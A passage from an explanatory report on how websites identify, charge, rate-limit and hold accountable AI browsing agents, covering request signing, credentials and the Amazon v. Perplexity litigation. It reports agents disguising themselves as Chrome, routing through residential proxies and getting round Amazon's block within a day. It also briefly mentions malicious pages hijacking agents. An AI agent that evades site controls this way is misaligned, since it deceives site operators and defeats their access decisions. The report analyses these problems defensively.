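| Signs its requests | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |
| Publishes a stable User-Agent and IP ranges | 7 |
| Uses a Chrome-like User-Agent and a home or local address | 6 |
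| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| No clear statement on robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or how it accesses websites | 16 |

The researchers did not test the agents, so some may have identified themselves without their developers documenting it. Only four developers sent substantive comments. Google began signing requests after the index's cutoff date.

Nobody seems to have published the share of agent traffic that carries a valid signature. Cloudflare checks signatures across its network and could presumably calculate that share, but the July 2026 report by Weiss and colleagues doesn't include it. The list of companies that sign is decent evidence of interest, but it doesn't show how much traffic they sign.

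### What operators get for signing

Cloudflare created a category for signed agents in August 2025, alongside its older list of verified bots. Lee explains in *The age of agents* that a verified bot such as GPTBot works for the company that runs it, while a signed agent generally takes instructions from an end user. To qualify, an agent must comply with Cloudflare's policy, and its platform must sign its requests. The first four signed agents were ChatGPT Agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block.

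Until July 2026, Cloudflare allowed all verified bots by default. It now requires their operators to represent themselves honestly and not abuse their access, but meeting these requirements only makes a bot eligible for admission. Each site's settings for search, training and agent traffic determine whether it gets in. Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default.

Other companies that check signatures have made different choices. This table combines the policies described by AWS (2025), Cloudflare, Akamai and OpenAI:

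| Who checks the signature | What happens to a recognised agent |
|---|---|
| AWS's website firewall | Allowed automatically |
| Vercel | ChatGPT's cloud browser gets in without any configuration by the site |
| Akamai | The site chooses to allow, challenge, delay or block it |
| Cloudflare | Depends on the site's settings; sites added since September 15, 2026 block agents on pages with ads by default |

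In the honeysite experiment, ChatGPT Agent, a well-known agent that signs its requests, failed the Turnstile bot test, while the unsigned Skyvern got through. The sites were using standard tools rather than rules written for signed agents, but an operator that saw this result would have had little reason to start signing.

Sites can also make hiding less attractive. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore describe a Cloudflare system that tracks a visitor's behavior throughout a session, so passing one test at the start is no longer enough. Cloudflare also planned to let sites show fake prices or stock levels to suspected malicious bots, and to queue useful ones, such as shopping agents, instead of blocking them.

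Fake prices could hurt a hidden shopping agent more than a block would, because the agent may recommend the wrong product instead of trying another shop. The danger is that a site will sometimes mistake a person for a bot and mislead a customer with a false price, which is worse than annoying them with an unnecessary CAPTCHA.

### Charging agents instead of refusing them

A site that would otherwise refuse an agent can offer it access for a fee. HTTP, the protocol browsers use to request pages, has a status code for this, 402 "Payment Required".

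Cloudflare has been testing such a system, Pay Per Crawl, since July 2025. A site can allow, charge or block each AI crawler that Cloudflare has identified. A crawler that has to pay receives a 402 response, and Cloudflare handles the payment. The system depends on identification because a site can't charge an unknown visitor.

*terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) proposes a version that a site can run on its own server. The site publishes its prices and conditions in a file that looks much like robots.txt. In one example, agents can read ordinary articles for free if they only quote and link to them, while crawlers collecting them for training pay $0.002 per request. Premium articles cost agents $0.01 each and are closed to training crawlers.

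The agent signs its request together with a statement of why it wants the page. If payment is due, it attaches a voucher it bought beforehand. The site checks the signature, its terms and the voucher, then sends the page with a signed receipt, a 402 response with the price, or a refusal. In a test of Chowdhury's prototype on a single processor, without real internet traffic, the full paid exchange added 0.65 milliseconds to a request, so checking would add very little delay.

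A signed statement of purpose can still be false. An operator could say it is fetching an article to answer a question and then train a model on it. The receipt would give the publisher evidence of what the operator promised, but Chowdhury acknowledges that no web protocol can control what happens to the text afterwards.

The price has to compete with the cost of evasion. At $0.002 per request, a million pages cost $2,000, about five times the $392 that the bulk scraper in the earlier example spent to fetch them through home connections. If that scraper loses nothing when a site detects it, the site would have to charge less than about $0.0004 per page to make paying cheaper than evasion. The research agent could accept a higher price, up to $0.0025 per article in the first example, because if a site detected it, it could fail to get an article that its user is waiting for.

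Better detection therefore lets a site charge more. If the chance of catching the research agent rose from 10% to 50%, hiding would cost its operator $0.0105 per article, so paying even the premium price of one cent would be cheaper.

The Stack reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wants to charge agents "fractions of a penny" per request. That could mean $0.002 or $0.0004, a fivefold difference.

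Cloudflare isn't sure that requests are the right thing to charge for. In July 2026 it began an experiment with the AI companies Ceramic.ai and You.com in which publishers earn money when their content appears in an answer. This could match payment more closely to an article's value, but publishers would need someone else to count the answers, whereas they can count requests in their own logs. You.com's agent will also be able to buy single premium items on demand, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

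### Who decides which agents to trust?

Any website can check a signature without asking Cloudflare or Amazon. But many sites leave the decision to the company that protects them, so a few companies have great influence over which agents get in.

Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, supports signatures but objects to this arrangement. An operator that wanted Cloudflare's recognition had to apply, meet its policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic. If an agent's traffic stopped, Cloudflare removed it from the list until the traffic returned. A new agent could therefore be prevented from sending the traffic it needed to earn recognition because it wasn't yet recognized. Nemethi accepts that these rules help keep the list reliable for Cloudflare's customers, but thinks they also protect the company's business.

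Cloudflare said in July 2026 that it was making the process more open and transparent. That may help small operators, but Cloudflare would still make the decisions.

One proposed remedy is to let other organisations publish lists of agents. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, describe a standard file, or card, in which an operator introduces its agent. The card can include:

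- the agent's name and a contact address
- whether it acts on a user's request or crawls by itself
- what it uses the data for and which robots.txt rules it follows
- how many requests sites should expect
- where to find its public keys

A registry is a list of links to such cards. Anyone could host one on an ordinary file server. The owner could require a login to keep it private, and could notify subscribers when adding or removing an agent. An association of shoe shops, for example, could keep a list of shopping agents that had behaved well, and its members could admit those agents regardless of Cloudflare's opinion.

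The cards don't solve the trust problem, because operators write their own and nearly every field is optional. A scammer can claim to obey robots.txt. The registry's owner still has to decide whom to include, and large protection companies don't have to accept anyone else's list. The draft would make it easier to have several gatekeepers, which is an improvement, but sites would have to want more than one.

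A small operator can also benefit from a larger company's reputation by renting its browser. Rijo reports that Amazon's AgentCore signs requests with the service's own key and that Amazon plans to add a separate key for each customer. Until it does, sites can't use the signature to tell a careful customer from an abusive one, so a shop that blocks Amazon's signature because of one customer also blocks the others.

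Cloudflare has proposed that platforms add a header naming the operator they are forwarding a request for. A shop could then apply its rule for that operator even when the request came through somebody else's browser. The shop would have to trust the platform to name the right operator.

If sites trusted every new signer immediately, this would help newcomers, but it would also help operators that replace a blocked domain with a cheap new one. Granting privileges gradually deals with throwaway domains but also puts honest start-ups at a disadvantage. A deposit that operators forfeit for abuse could shorten the wait, but it would favour companies with money.

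Operators also worry, with good reason, that signatures make blocking easier. Lee notes that Cloudflare always gives its own signed cloud browser a bot score of 1, the score for certainly automated traffic. A site that blocks all low-scoring visitors would block this browser too, unless the site made an exception. Chowdhury's answer is to reserve some benefits for signed requests, such as access to a user's newspaper subscription. That benefit gives an agent a good reason to sign only if its user has a subscription.

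### Does signing push hidden agents out?

Signing could put pressure on hidden agents if sites became more suspicious of everyone who didn't sign, but that would include people, who don't sign either.

In the earlier false-alarm example, agents made 0.2% of a site's million visits. Suppose 80% of those agents start signing and the site admits them without using its detector.

| | No agents sign | 80% of agents sign |
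|---|---|---|
| Unsigned agent visits | 2,000 | 400 |
| Unsigned agent visits flagged | 1,900 | 380 |
| Human visits flagged | 9,980 | 9,980 |
| Human share of flags | 84% | 96% |

The site no longer has to guess about 1,600 agent visits, but an unsigned visitor that it flags is now even more likely to be a person. The agents that still don't sign may behave worse on average, which would justify a stronger response to them, but that response would mostly affect the site's own customers.

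A site can require signatures where people don't need anonymous access, such as for bulk downloads or pages that take a lot of computation to produce. People could still log in to reach the same material, so a hidden scraper would have to pay for accounts.

Raman is more optimistic. In *AWS Just Backed Signed Bot Traffic*, Raman contrasts signing with the half of the industry that disguises its browsers and rotates residential proxies, and argues that only signing will still work after the next improvement in detection. Raman, whose company Anchor Browser sells a signed browser for agents, has a commercial interest in this prediction, and the evidence so far is weak. Chowdhury acknowledges that terms.txt cannot force a client to sign.

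To test whether incentives work, Chowdhury proposes that sites publish their terms, issue receipts and see whether operators behave differently within a year. If they don't, the sites' offers were not enough of an incentive. The proposal dates from September 2026, so there are no results yet.

For now, signatures mainly identify agents whose operators are willing to be known. An undecided operator, such as the one behind the research agent, may also choose to sign if sites offer it access at a reasonable price and it has a reputation to protect. The scraper that every site refuses has no reason to sign, however widely signatures are adopted.

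A shop therefore needs rules that also work when an agent doesn't identify itself. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, advises organisations to check the evidence that signed agents provide and to limit important actions whoever takes them. If somebody orders 40 pairs of boots on an account that's normally used to buy one, the shop can ask the account holder to confirm the order without first working out whether a person or an agent placed it.

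## Can a site hold one user of a shared agent to account?

The shop can use a valid signature to confirm that agent.example sent a request, but a million people may be using that agent. If a few of them order boots with stolen cards, the shop can either block the agent, which also turns away its honest users, or keep admitting it and absorb the losses.

Suppose the agent brings the shop 10,000 orders a day, of which 20 are fraudulent. The shop earns €10 on an honest order and loses €120 on a fraudulent one. Fraud costs it €2,400 a day, but blocking the agent would cost it €99,800 a day in lost profit. Blocking the agent saves the shop money only if more than one order in 13 is fraudulent, even if a handful of people are behind all the fraud.

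Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) points out that a platform's agents all run on the same software and hardware, so a site can't use fingerprints to tell one user from another. Web Bot Auth doesn't help either, because its signatures are designed not to identify the user.

### Duties that survive the intermediary

Cloudflare returned to the problem in November 2026 with a position paper, *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)*, which describes agents as intermediaries that hide users from the servers they visit. According to Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, the paper lists 14 resulting problems, such as disputed purchases and articles whose ads nobody sees, and argues that websites bear the burden of nearly all of them.

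Sites have dealt with VPNs and other intermediaries by blocking them and asking people to switch them off. Cloudflare argues that this will stop working when most traffic comes from agents. It doesn't say when that will happen. Packer's count of one agent in 500 visitors suggests it won't be soon, although agent traffic is growing quickly.

Under what Cloudflare calls the Intermediation Principle, the business relationship between a user and a site, and everyone's security responsibilities, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". If a shop would close a woman's account for repeatedly returning worn boots, it should be able to do the same when her agent arranges the returns. The agent and its operator should also be accountable, because an agent can work around the clock and do many things at once, which no human customer could.

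The paper also sets out a four-level scale of user identity and announces a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, which will take the work to standards bodies. Cloudflare did not name the coalition's members. It matters whether they include agent operators, because operators would have to supply most of the information that sites lack.

### A code for each account

Cloudflare already offers its larger customers a way to act against a single user, the Hashed User ID. When somebody logs in to a site, Cloudflare converts the username into an opaque code. The same username always gives the same code on one site and a different code on another. In this example the codes are invented:

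| Who logs in | Site | Code |
|---|---|---|
| The woman, through her agent | shop.example | 7f3a |
| The woman, by hand | shop.example | 7f3a |
| Another user of the same agent | shop.example | c219 |
| The woman, through her agent | books.example | 04be |

According to Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection*, a site can use the codes to find its most active users, see how many IP addresses and devices each one uses, and block individual users. If four accounts placed the 20 fraudulent orders, the shop can block those four codes and keep admitting the agent. Residential proxies don't help the fraudsters here, because a new IP address doesn't change the code, and an account that logs in from 200 homes in a day will stand out.

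A shop could always suspend an account without Cloudflare's help. The code mainly lets Cloudflare apply the rule before a request reaches the shop's server and lets the shop's staff study an account's activity without seeing the username.

Two shops can't match their customers by comparing codes, but they could still compare email addresses. Cloudflare processes the logins on both sites and creates both codes, so customers have to trust it not to link them.

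The agent's operator can't issue a customer a new code, because the code comes from her login at the shop. But anyone can get a new one by opening another account. That might cost 12 cents if the shop verifies phone numbers, or nothing if it asks only for an email address. Cloudflare tries to make this harder by flagging disposable and random-looking email addresses. An agent that browses without logging in won't have a code. If a thief logs in with a stolen password, the shop ends up blocking the victim's account.

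An operator could fill part of this gap by sending its own pseudonym for each user, again different for each site. The shop could then limit users who hadn't logged in, but it would have to trust the operator not to give a customer a new pseudonym whenever she reached her limit. A second limit on the whole agent would reduce that risk. If the shop allowed 100 requests an hour per pseudonym and 20,000 for the agent, a customer with extra pseudonyms could use up other customers' allowance but couldn't raise the agent's total above 20,000.

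### A permission the shop can check

An account code shows whose account an agent is using, but not whether the account holder wanted what the agent bought. Sharif explains in a draft framework for the IETF that the web's login protocols assume a person signs in and then supervises the session. But an agent may act for hours after its user has stopped watching.

A delegation credential is a signed statement of what the agent may do. Suppose the woman's phone holds a private key, and she has registered the matching public key with her account at the shop. Before the agent sets off, her phone shows her this permission and signs it when she approves:

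| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Given by | The key registered to her account |
| Given to | The agent's public key |
| Valid at | shop.example |
| Allows | Buying one pair of boots |
| Limit | €120, including delivery |
| Expires | December 1, 2026, 18:00 UTC |
| Serial number | 58213 |

The agent sends this permission with its order and signs the order with its own private key. The shop then makes four checks:

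1. It checks the woman's signature against the public key on her account.
2. It checks the agent's signature against the key named in the permission. Somebody who had merely copied the permission would fail here.
3. It compares the order with the limits. It refuses boots at €129, or any order at 18:05.
4. It looks up the serial number to see whether she has cancelled the permission or the agent has already used it.

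Without the last check, the agent could buy a €110 pair five times, and each order would be within the limit. A budget that covers several shops is harder to enforce, because no shop knows what the others have sold her. Her card issuer could enforce it, since it processes every payment. Nobody can automatically check an instruction such as "comfortable".

A permission also limits the damage if a malicious page takes control of the agent. The attacker might make it buy the wrong boots, but not a €900 pair.

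Many services already use a related method, OAuth. The shop asks the woman to log in and approve the agent, then gives the agent a token with limited rights, so she doesn't have to give the agent her password. Loosemore expects systems like this to remain the foundation. He thinks the new difficulty is turning a person's instruction into limits that another organisation can check without learning more about that person than it needs. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper on agents and access control, also lists delegated authority among the long-term questions.

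The standards work is at an early stage. A draft posted to the IETF calls for agent identities tied to a human and for explicit delegation, but defines no protocol. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar asks for open standards that let others verify a person's authorisation and its limits. He heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards.

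The IETF held an exploratory session on Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT) at its 127th meeting, in San Francisco. Two existing working groups, OAuth and WIMSE (which deals with the identities of running programs), also met jointly. According to Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), they discussed whether an identifier stands for a piece of software or for one running copy of it.

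That distinction matters when an agent passes work to a subagent. The boots agent might leave payment to another program and give it a second signed statement, which lets it pay up to €120 but not change the delivery address. The shop could check the chain from the woman to the program that pays, as long as each statement only narrowed the one before. But the shop also learns more about how she organises her life as the chain gets longer.

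### Counting requests without knowing who sends them

A site that only wants to limit how many requests each user makes can use anonymous credentials instead of names or accounts. These enforce the limit without showing the site which requests came from the same person.

These credentials involve two roles besides the user and the site. An attester checks something about the user, and an issuer then supplies the credential. For a cloud agent, the operator could be the attester, because its users already log in to its service.

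The simplest version uses single-use tokens with blind signatures, in which the issuer signs a number without seeing it. The Privacy Pass standard works this way. In the following example, the issuer's public number is 3, its private number is 7, and all results are remainders after dividing by 33.

1. The user's software picks a random serial number, 5, and a second number, 2, to disguise it.
2. It sends the issuer 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7.
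3. The issuer confirms that the user hasn't used up this hour's tokens, then signs the disguised number by computing 7⁷, which leaves 28.
4. The software divides by 2 to remove the disguise, which gives 14. The token is the pair (5, 14).
5. The shop computes 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5. This matches the serial number, so the token is genuine. The shop records the 5 and refuses any later request that uses it.

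The issuer has seen 7 and 28, and the shop has seen 5 and 14. They can't connect the two pairs even if they compare records, because other serial numbers, disguised differently, would also have produced a 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

Single-use tokens have drawbacks for agents. Getting a thousand of them requires exchanging about 500 KB of messages with the issuer. If a user uses the same token at two sites, it reveals to them that it came from the same user. Nobody can cancel tokens that the issuer has already handed out.

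An Anonymous Rate-limited Credential (ARC) replaces the batch of tokens with one credential that the user can use a fixed number of times at each site. Suppose the limit is 100. The credential contains a secret that only the user's software has. For each request, the software picks a number from 1 to 100 that it hasn't yet used at that site, and computes a tag from the number, the secret and the site's name. It sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that the tag comes from a valid credential, which the site can check without learning the secret.

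The shop accepts each tag once. The 101st request has to reuse a number, so it produces a tag the shop has already seen. The shop knows that somebody has reached the limit, but not who, or which of the other 99 tags belong to the same person. The calculation includes the shop's name, so all the tags are different at another shop. Issuing a new credential every hour makes the limit hourly.

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) work more like a prepaid card. The credential holds a balance. With each request, the user proves that enough credit remains without revealing how much, and the shop then replaces the credential with one that has a lower balance. The shop can deduct more credit for a page that takes more resources to produce or a request that looks suspicious, and it can cut the user off by not issuing a replacement.

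The server times in this table come from Cloudflare's measurements and include issuing the credentials:

| | Single-use tokens | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several requests at once | Yes | Yes | No |
| Site can cut off the holder | No | No | Yes |
| Server time for 1,000 uses | 0.16 seconds (fastest type) | 0.74 seconds | 1.8 seconds |

Cloudflare suggests combining the last two. An ARC that works only once per site lets the user in, and the shop gives her an ACT in return. If she misbehaves, the shop doesn't renew the ACT. She can't start again at that shop because she has already used her ARC there, but other shops will still admit her.

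The shop can act only while it is handling the credential. If a bank reports a stolen card three weeks after the order, the shop cannot find the anonymous credential used for that order, so it still needs an account or an order record for purchases.

### What address rotation no longer buys

A scraper can change its address with every request, but its credential still allows only 100 requests an hour. The million-page scraper from the earlier example would need 10,000 credentials to finish in an hour. Unlike extra addresses, extra credentials cost money, and the price depends on what the attester requires. If each one requires a 12-cent account, the total is $1,200, about three times what the scraper spent on everything else.

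A scraper that spread the same million requests over a day would pay much less. It would need only 417 accounts, which cost about $50, and could reuse them the next day. The limit therefore works much better if sites can cut off abused credentials, or if the attester requires something harder to buy than a phone number.

A personhood credential is stricter because each person can have only one. Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla are developing a related protocol called PACT. *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a site that already knows a person issues a token, which other sites can accept without being able to track that person. The user's agent could also present the token, so it would show that a human is behind the request, but not whether the human or the agent sent it.

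People could still rent their credentials out. Apps already pay people for their "unused bandwidth", and another app could presumably pay them for unused requests. But a scraper that needed 417 personhood credentials would have to rent or steal them from 417 different people.

### Who hands out the credentials?

A site that accepts anonymous credentials has to trust the attester and the issuer instead of an IP address. An operator that acts as attester risks its reputation if it lets users have too many credentials, because the issuer can stop accepting its attestations. But the operator also has a reason to be generous, since its customers want their agents to keep working.

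Such generosity would be hard to detect. If an attester gave one scraper 50 credentials, its requests to a shop would look exactly like those of 50 honest people. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) acknowledges that sites have no way to report back on the quality of an issuer's tokens, which also makes it hard for new issuers to earn trust.

In their current form, ARC and ACT also require the issuer and the site to share a private key. A credential that Cloudflare issues therefore works only on sites behind Cloudflare. Researchers are exploring versions that any site could check, but until those are ready, the design favours companies that already handle traffic for many websites.

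Cloudflare describes the problem as a trilemma, because a system for controlling access can have at most two of decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. The open web is decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can come back under a new identity. Logging in everywhere through a known account makes people accountable but reveals their activity. Anonymous credentials offer anonymity and accountability, but somebody has to decide which issuers to accept.

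The anonymity is also limited. Cookies, IP addresses and the timing of requests can still link visits. The operator of a cloud agent can see everything its agent does, whatever credential the agent presents to the shop.

### The case against compulsory identity

Flanagan's main worry is that services could connect what a person's agents do in different places. An agent's instructions can reveal much more than a browsing history. A list of airline websites suggests that somebody is travelling, while an instruction to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets the user to a secret job interview reveals her health, her budget and her plans to leave her employer.

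An agent that gave its user's name to every site that asked would also serve that user badly. In *User Agents*, a note published by the web standards body W3C, Yasskin and Capadisli (2026) argue that software acting for a person on the web owes that person protection, honesty and loyalty, and should put the user's interests first when they conflict with somebody else's.

Cloudflare promotes anonymous proofs but admits that they carry a risk of their own. Once browsers can prove that a visitor has passed a CAPTCHA, sites can demand other proofs, such as one that the visitor's device comes from an approved manufacturer. That would shut out people with older or unusual devices. Cloudflare proposes judging any such system by whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device and browser and still get access to the web. It still supports anonymous credentials because it expects sites that can't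 control agents to start requiring an account to read anything.

Perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent's user, as Flanagan accepts, is that somebody has to bear the loss when the agent buys the wrong thing or leaks a secret. But she points out that a service can establish an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. A newspaper that offers three free articles a month only needs to count the articles read, and a shop that delivers boots already has a name and an address. Compulsory identification would therefore expose people most during ordinary browsing, where sites have the least need for it.

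### Limits that apply whoever is acting

Most of these schemes don't cover local agents, which run on the user's device. Cloudflare's position paper deals mainly with agents that run remotely, and discusses local ones only near the end. An agent in the woman's logged-in browser looks like her to the shop, and may present no signature, permission or anonymous credential. Such agents may become common because every major AI platform now includes a browser that an agent can drive, according to *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026).

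The Hashed User ID still works in this case because it depends on the login, not the agent. It identifies the account but can't show whether the woman or her software pressed the button. PACT wouldn't show that either, although TechSpot reports that its planned uses include local agents working under a person's supervision. Proof-of-Agentness, the challenge designed for a language model to answer, could show that a model was involved but not whose it was.

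Loosemore's "Know Your Agent" proposal is to check whatever evidence an agent carries and to limit important actions regardless. It assumes that many agents will be indistinguishable from customers. Besides asking the account holder to confirm an action, an organisation can cap spending, send a receipt, and provide a way to undo the action. (The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) uses "Know Your Agent" for a separate identity framework.)

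For the shop, this could mean letting anyone using the account search freely and buy one pair of boots, with a receipt sent to the account holder. An expensive order to a new address would need her confirmation, and a request to close the account would take effect after a few days, so that she could cancel it. These rules also protect her from a thief with her password. Confirmations and delays slow honest customers down, so the shop has to reserve them for actions where a mistake would be serious.

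Limiting what each person can do doesn't help when the problem is the number of people acting. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. Each objector may have had a right to object, and a limit of one objection per household would not have reduced the total.

A confirmation also has to reach the person by a route the agent can't use. If the woman has given her agent access to her email, the agent can read a code the shop sends there and type it in. An approval that needs her fingerprint on her phone would be much harder for the agent to give without her.

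## Who answers in law for what an agent does on a website?

A shop that can't keep an agent out by technical means can go to court, but it has to name a defendant. Four parties were involved in the boots agent's visit: the woman who gave the instruction, the agent's operator, the company that sold the operator a residential proxy, and the family in Lyon whose television relayed the request. The first US appeals court to consider a case like this had simpler facts, because the agent ran on its user's own computer and everybody knew which company had made it.

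### Amazon's complaint about Comet

Comet is a web browser made by Perplexity, the AI search company in the 2025 dispute over crawling. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can shop for the user. In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) said it had noticed the agent in its store in early August, and that Perplexity had tried to hide it by identifying Comet as Google Chrome. Perplexity refused to make the agent identify itself, so Amazon blocked the agent. By Amazon's account, Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours that got around the block.

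Amazon sued Perplexity that November. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon identify when the agent was active. Amazon wanted the string so that it could block the agent.

But no US statute gave Amazon an obvious claim over a missing label, so it relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or went beyond the access it had, and obtained information by doing so. It also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon also sued under California's equivalent law.

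In March 2026, a district court judge granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept Perplexity's shopping agent out of Amazon's store while the case went on, though the judge thought the question was close. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect.

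### The user does the accessing

On August 4, three appeal judges lifted the injunction. Their reasoning depended on how Comet works:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions on where to go next.
4. The user's browser carries them out.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The Supreme Court had held in 2021 that accessing a computer means entering it, and the judges concluded that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves count as entry.

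Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity was steering it through customers' password-protected accounts. The judges held instead that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help, in a passage quoted in Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The Assistant itself could not be the intruder either, because the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

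The CFAA is also a criminal law, and courts resolve real ambiguities in criminal laws in favour of the accused. The judges worried that Amazon's reading "could expose users themselves to criminal liability" for helping Perplexity gain access. California's law defines access more broadly, but it still applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, so Amazon's claim under that law failed too.

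Two earlier cases support different answers. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had willingly shared their passwords. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a district court found that a browser extension wasn't accessing Meta's servers when it passively collected data that Meta had already sent to users. The Assistant does more than that extension, but Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) points out that the *Power Ventures* judges mostly analysed authorisation and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook.

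Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Amazon said the Assistant made shopping worse, but the judges expected customers to blame the Assistant they had chosen to use.

The digital rights group EFF had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, and the judges adopted EFF's description of the technology. EFF welcomed the decision because it believes large companies too often use the CFAA to bully newcomers. On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on September 10.

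The decision is narrower than some headlines suggested. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) says the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to prove, on the evidence so far, that Perplexity itself had accessed its site. They did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, whether Amazon had lost $5,000, or whether a developer with more control over its agent could be the one accessing a site. The case has gone back to the district court, where Amazon can still try to prove its claims.

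### What Amazon can still claim

In a footnote, the judges said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon soon relied on those terms. On September 20, it began blocking Muse, Meta's shopping agent, and showing Muse's users a notice that an unauthorised agent breached conditions they had accepted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and Meta had declined. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' passwords. Meta says that Muse cannot see the passwords.

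Muse is presumably easier to block than Comet because its requests come almost entirely from the cloud.

The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about its servers. This is only an allegation, but if Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's directly, the judges' main reason for finding no access would no longer apply.

Contract claims can succeed where CFAA claims fail. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that scraping public pages was not access "without authorization". The district court later found that the scraper, hiQ, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

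A contract binds only the parties who agreed to it. A customer with an Amazon account has accepted Amazon's terms, but a scraper that never logs in may not have accepted them. In 2024, a federal judge in California ruled for the proxy provider Bright Data against Meta because Meta's terms did not prohibit scraping public pages while logged out.

Amazon could also argue that Perplexity induces customers to break their contracts (tortious interference) or interferes with Amazon's property, in this case its servers (trespass to chattels). The appeal judges expressly left claims of this kind open.

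The contract makes the customer the easiest party to hold responsible, but a shop would gain little by suing a woman over a pair of boots and would be much more likely to close her account. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the blog's owner, Eric Goldman, says relying on such terms is difficult because if every site can set binding rules on how people visit it, ordinary users could break rules they have never read. But Amazon had made its wishes about agents clear, and Goldman sees a case for the law backing them.

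### If the browser runs on the operator's servers

In the Comet case, the person who gave the instruction also owned the computer that contacted Amazon. With a cloud agent, the user and the computer's owner are different parties, and a residential proxy adds a third party.

| | Comet | Cloud agent | Cloud agent using a residential proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks for the boots | The user | The user | The user |
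| Where the browser runs | The user's computer | The operator's servers | The operator's servers |
| Whose connection reaches the shop | The user's | The operator's | The family's in Lyon |

The operator of a cloud agent can't argue that its servers never contact the shop, which was the argument that helped Perplexity most. It could still argue that the user accesses the shop herself, through a browser she rents. Goldman mentions a case that might help, in which a court held that customers of an online video-recording service made the copies themselves because they pressed the button.

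Even if the operator does access the shop, the shop has to prove that the operator had no authorisation. *hiQ* makes that difficult for public product pages. The shop would have its best case against an operator whose agent keeps logging in to customers' accounts after the shop has told the operator to stop, as in *Power Ventures*. A signed request would make such a case easier to prove, because the signature links the visit to the operator's URL.

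Routing the request through the family's television shouldn't help the operator much. The operator could claim that the television, not its own servers, contacted the shop, but the encrypted session still runs between the shop and the operator's browser. A court that looked only at which machine opened the connection would have to treat the family as the visitor, which makes little sense under a law about intentional access, because the family never asked for boots.

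Changing IP addresses can count against an operator. In *Craigslist v. 3Taps* (2013), a federal court in California let a CFAA claim proceed against a company that had switched addresses to get around a block after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. *hiQ* has since weakened that reasoning for public pages, but a jury could still take the switching as evidence that the company knew it was unwelcome.

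Goldman also discusses *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), which is closer to the proxy case. The facts are unclear, but as he understands them, RMG supplied ticket brokers with buying software and relayed their requests through many IP addresses to avoid blocks. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Goldman wonders whether, under the Comet reasoning, Ticketmaster would now have a claim only against the brokers, or whether Amazon should win against Perplexity on other grounds.

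Wilson Sonsini advises agent companies to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents visit. This is sensible legal advice, but it could make attribution harder, because a company that follows it will build local agents. These are the hardest for a site to recognise, and their developers have the least reason to sign the agents' requests.

### Suing over a broken lock

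Companies whose content is scraped through disguised traffic have sued under a different law. In October 2025, Reddit sued four companies over posts taken from Google's search results. It alleges that SerpApi, which sells copies of those results, and the proxy companies Oxylabs and AWMProxy got around Google's defences against bots, and that Perplexity used data obtained this way. Google separately sued SerpApi that December.

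Both suits rely on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 with problems such as copied films in mind. The section prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It separately prohibits selling a product or service designed mainly for that purpose. On the plaintiffs' theory, Google's test for keeping out bots is such a measure, and a scraper bypasses it by posing as thousands of household visitors.

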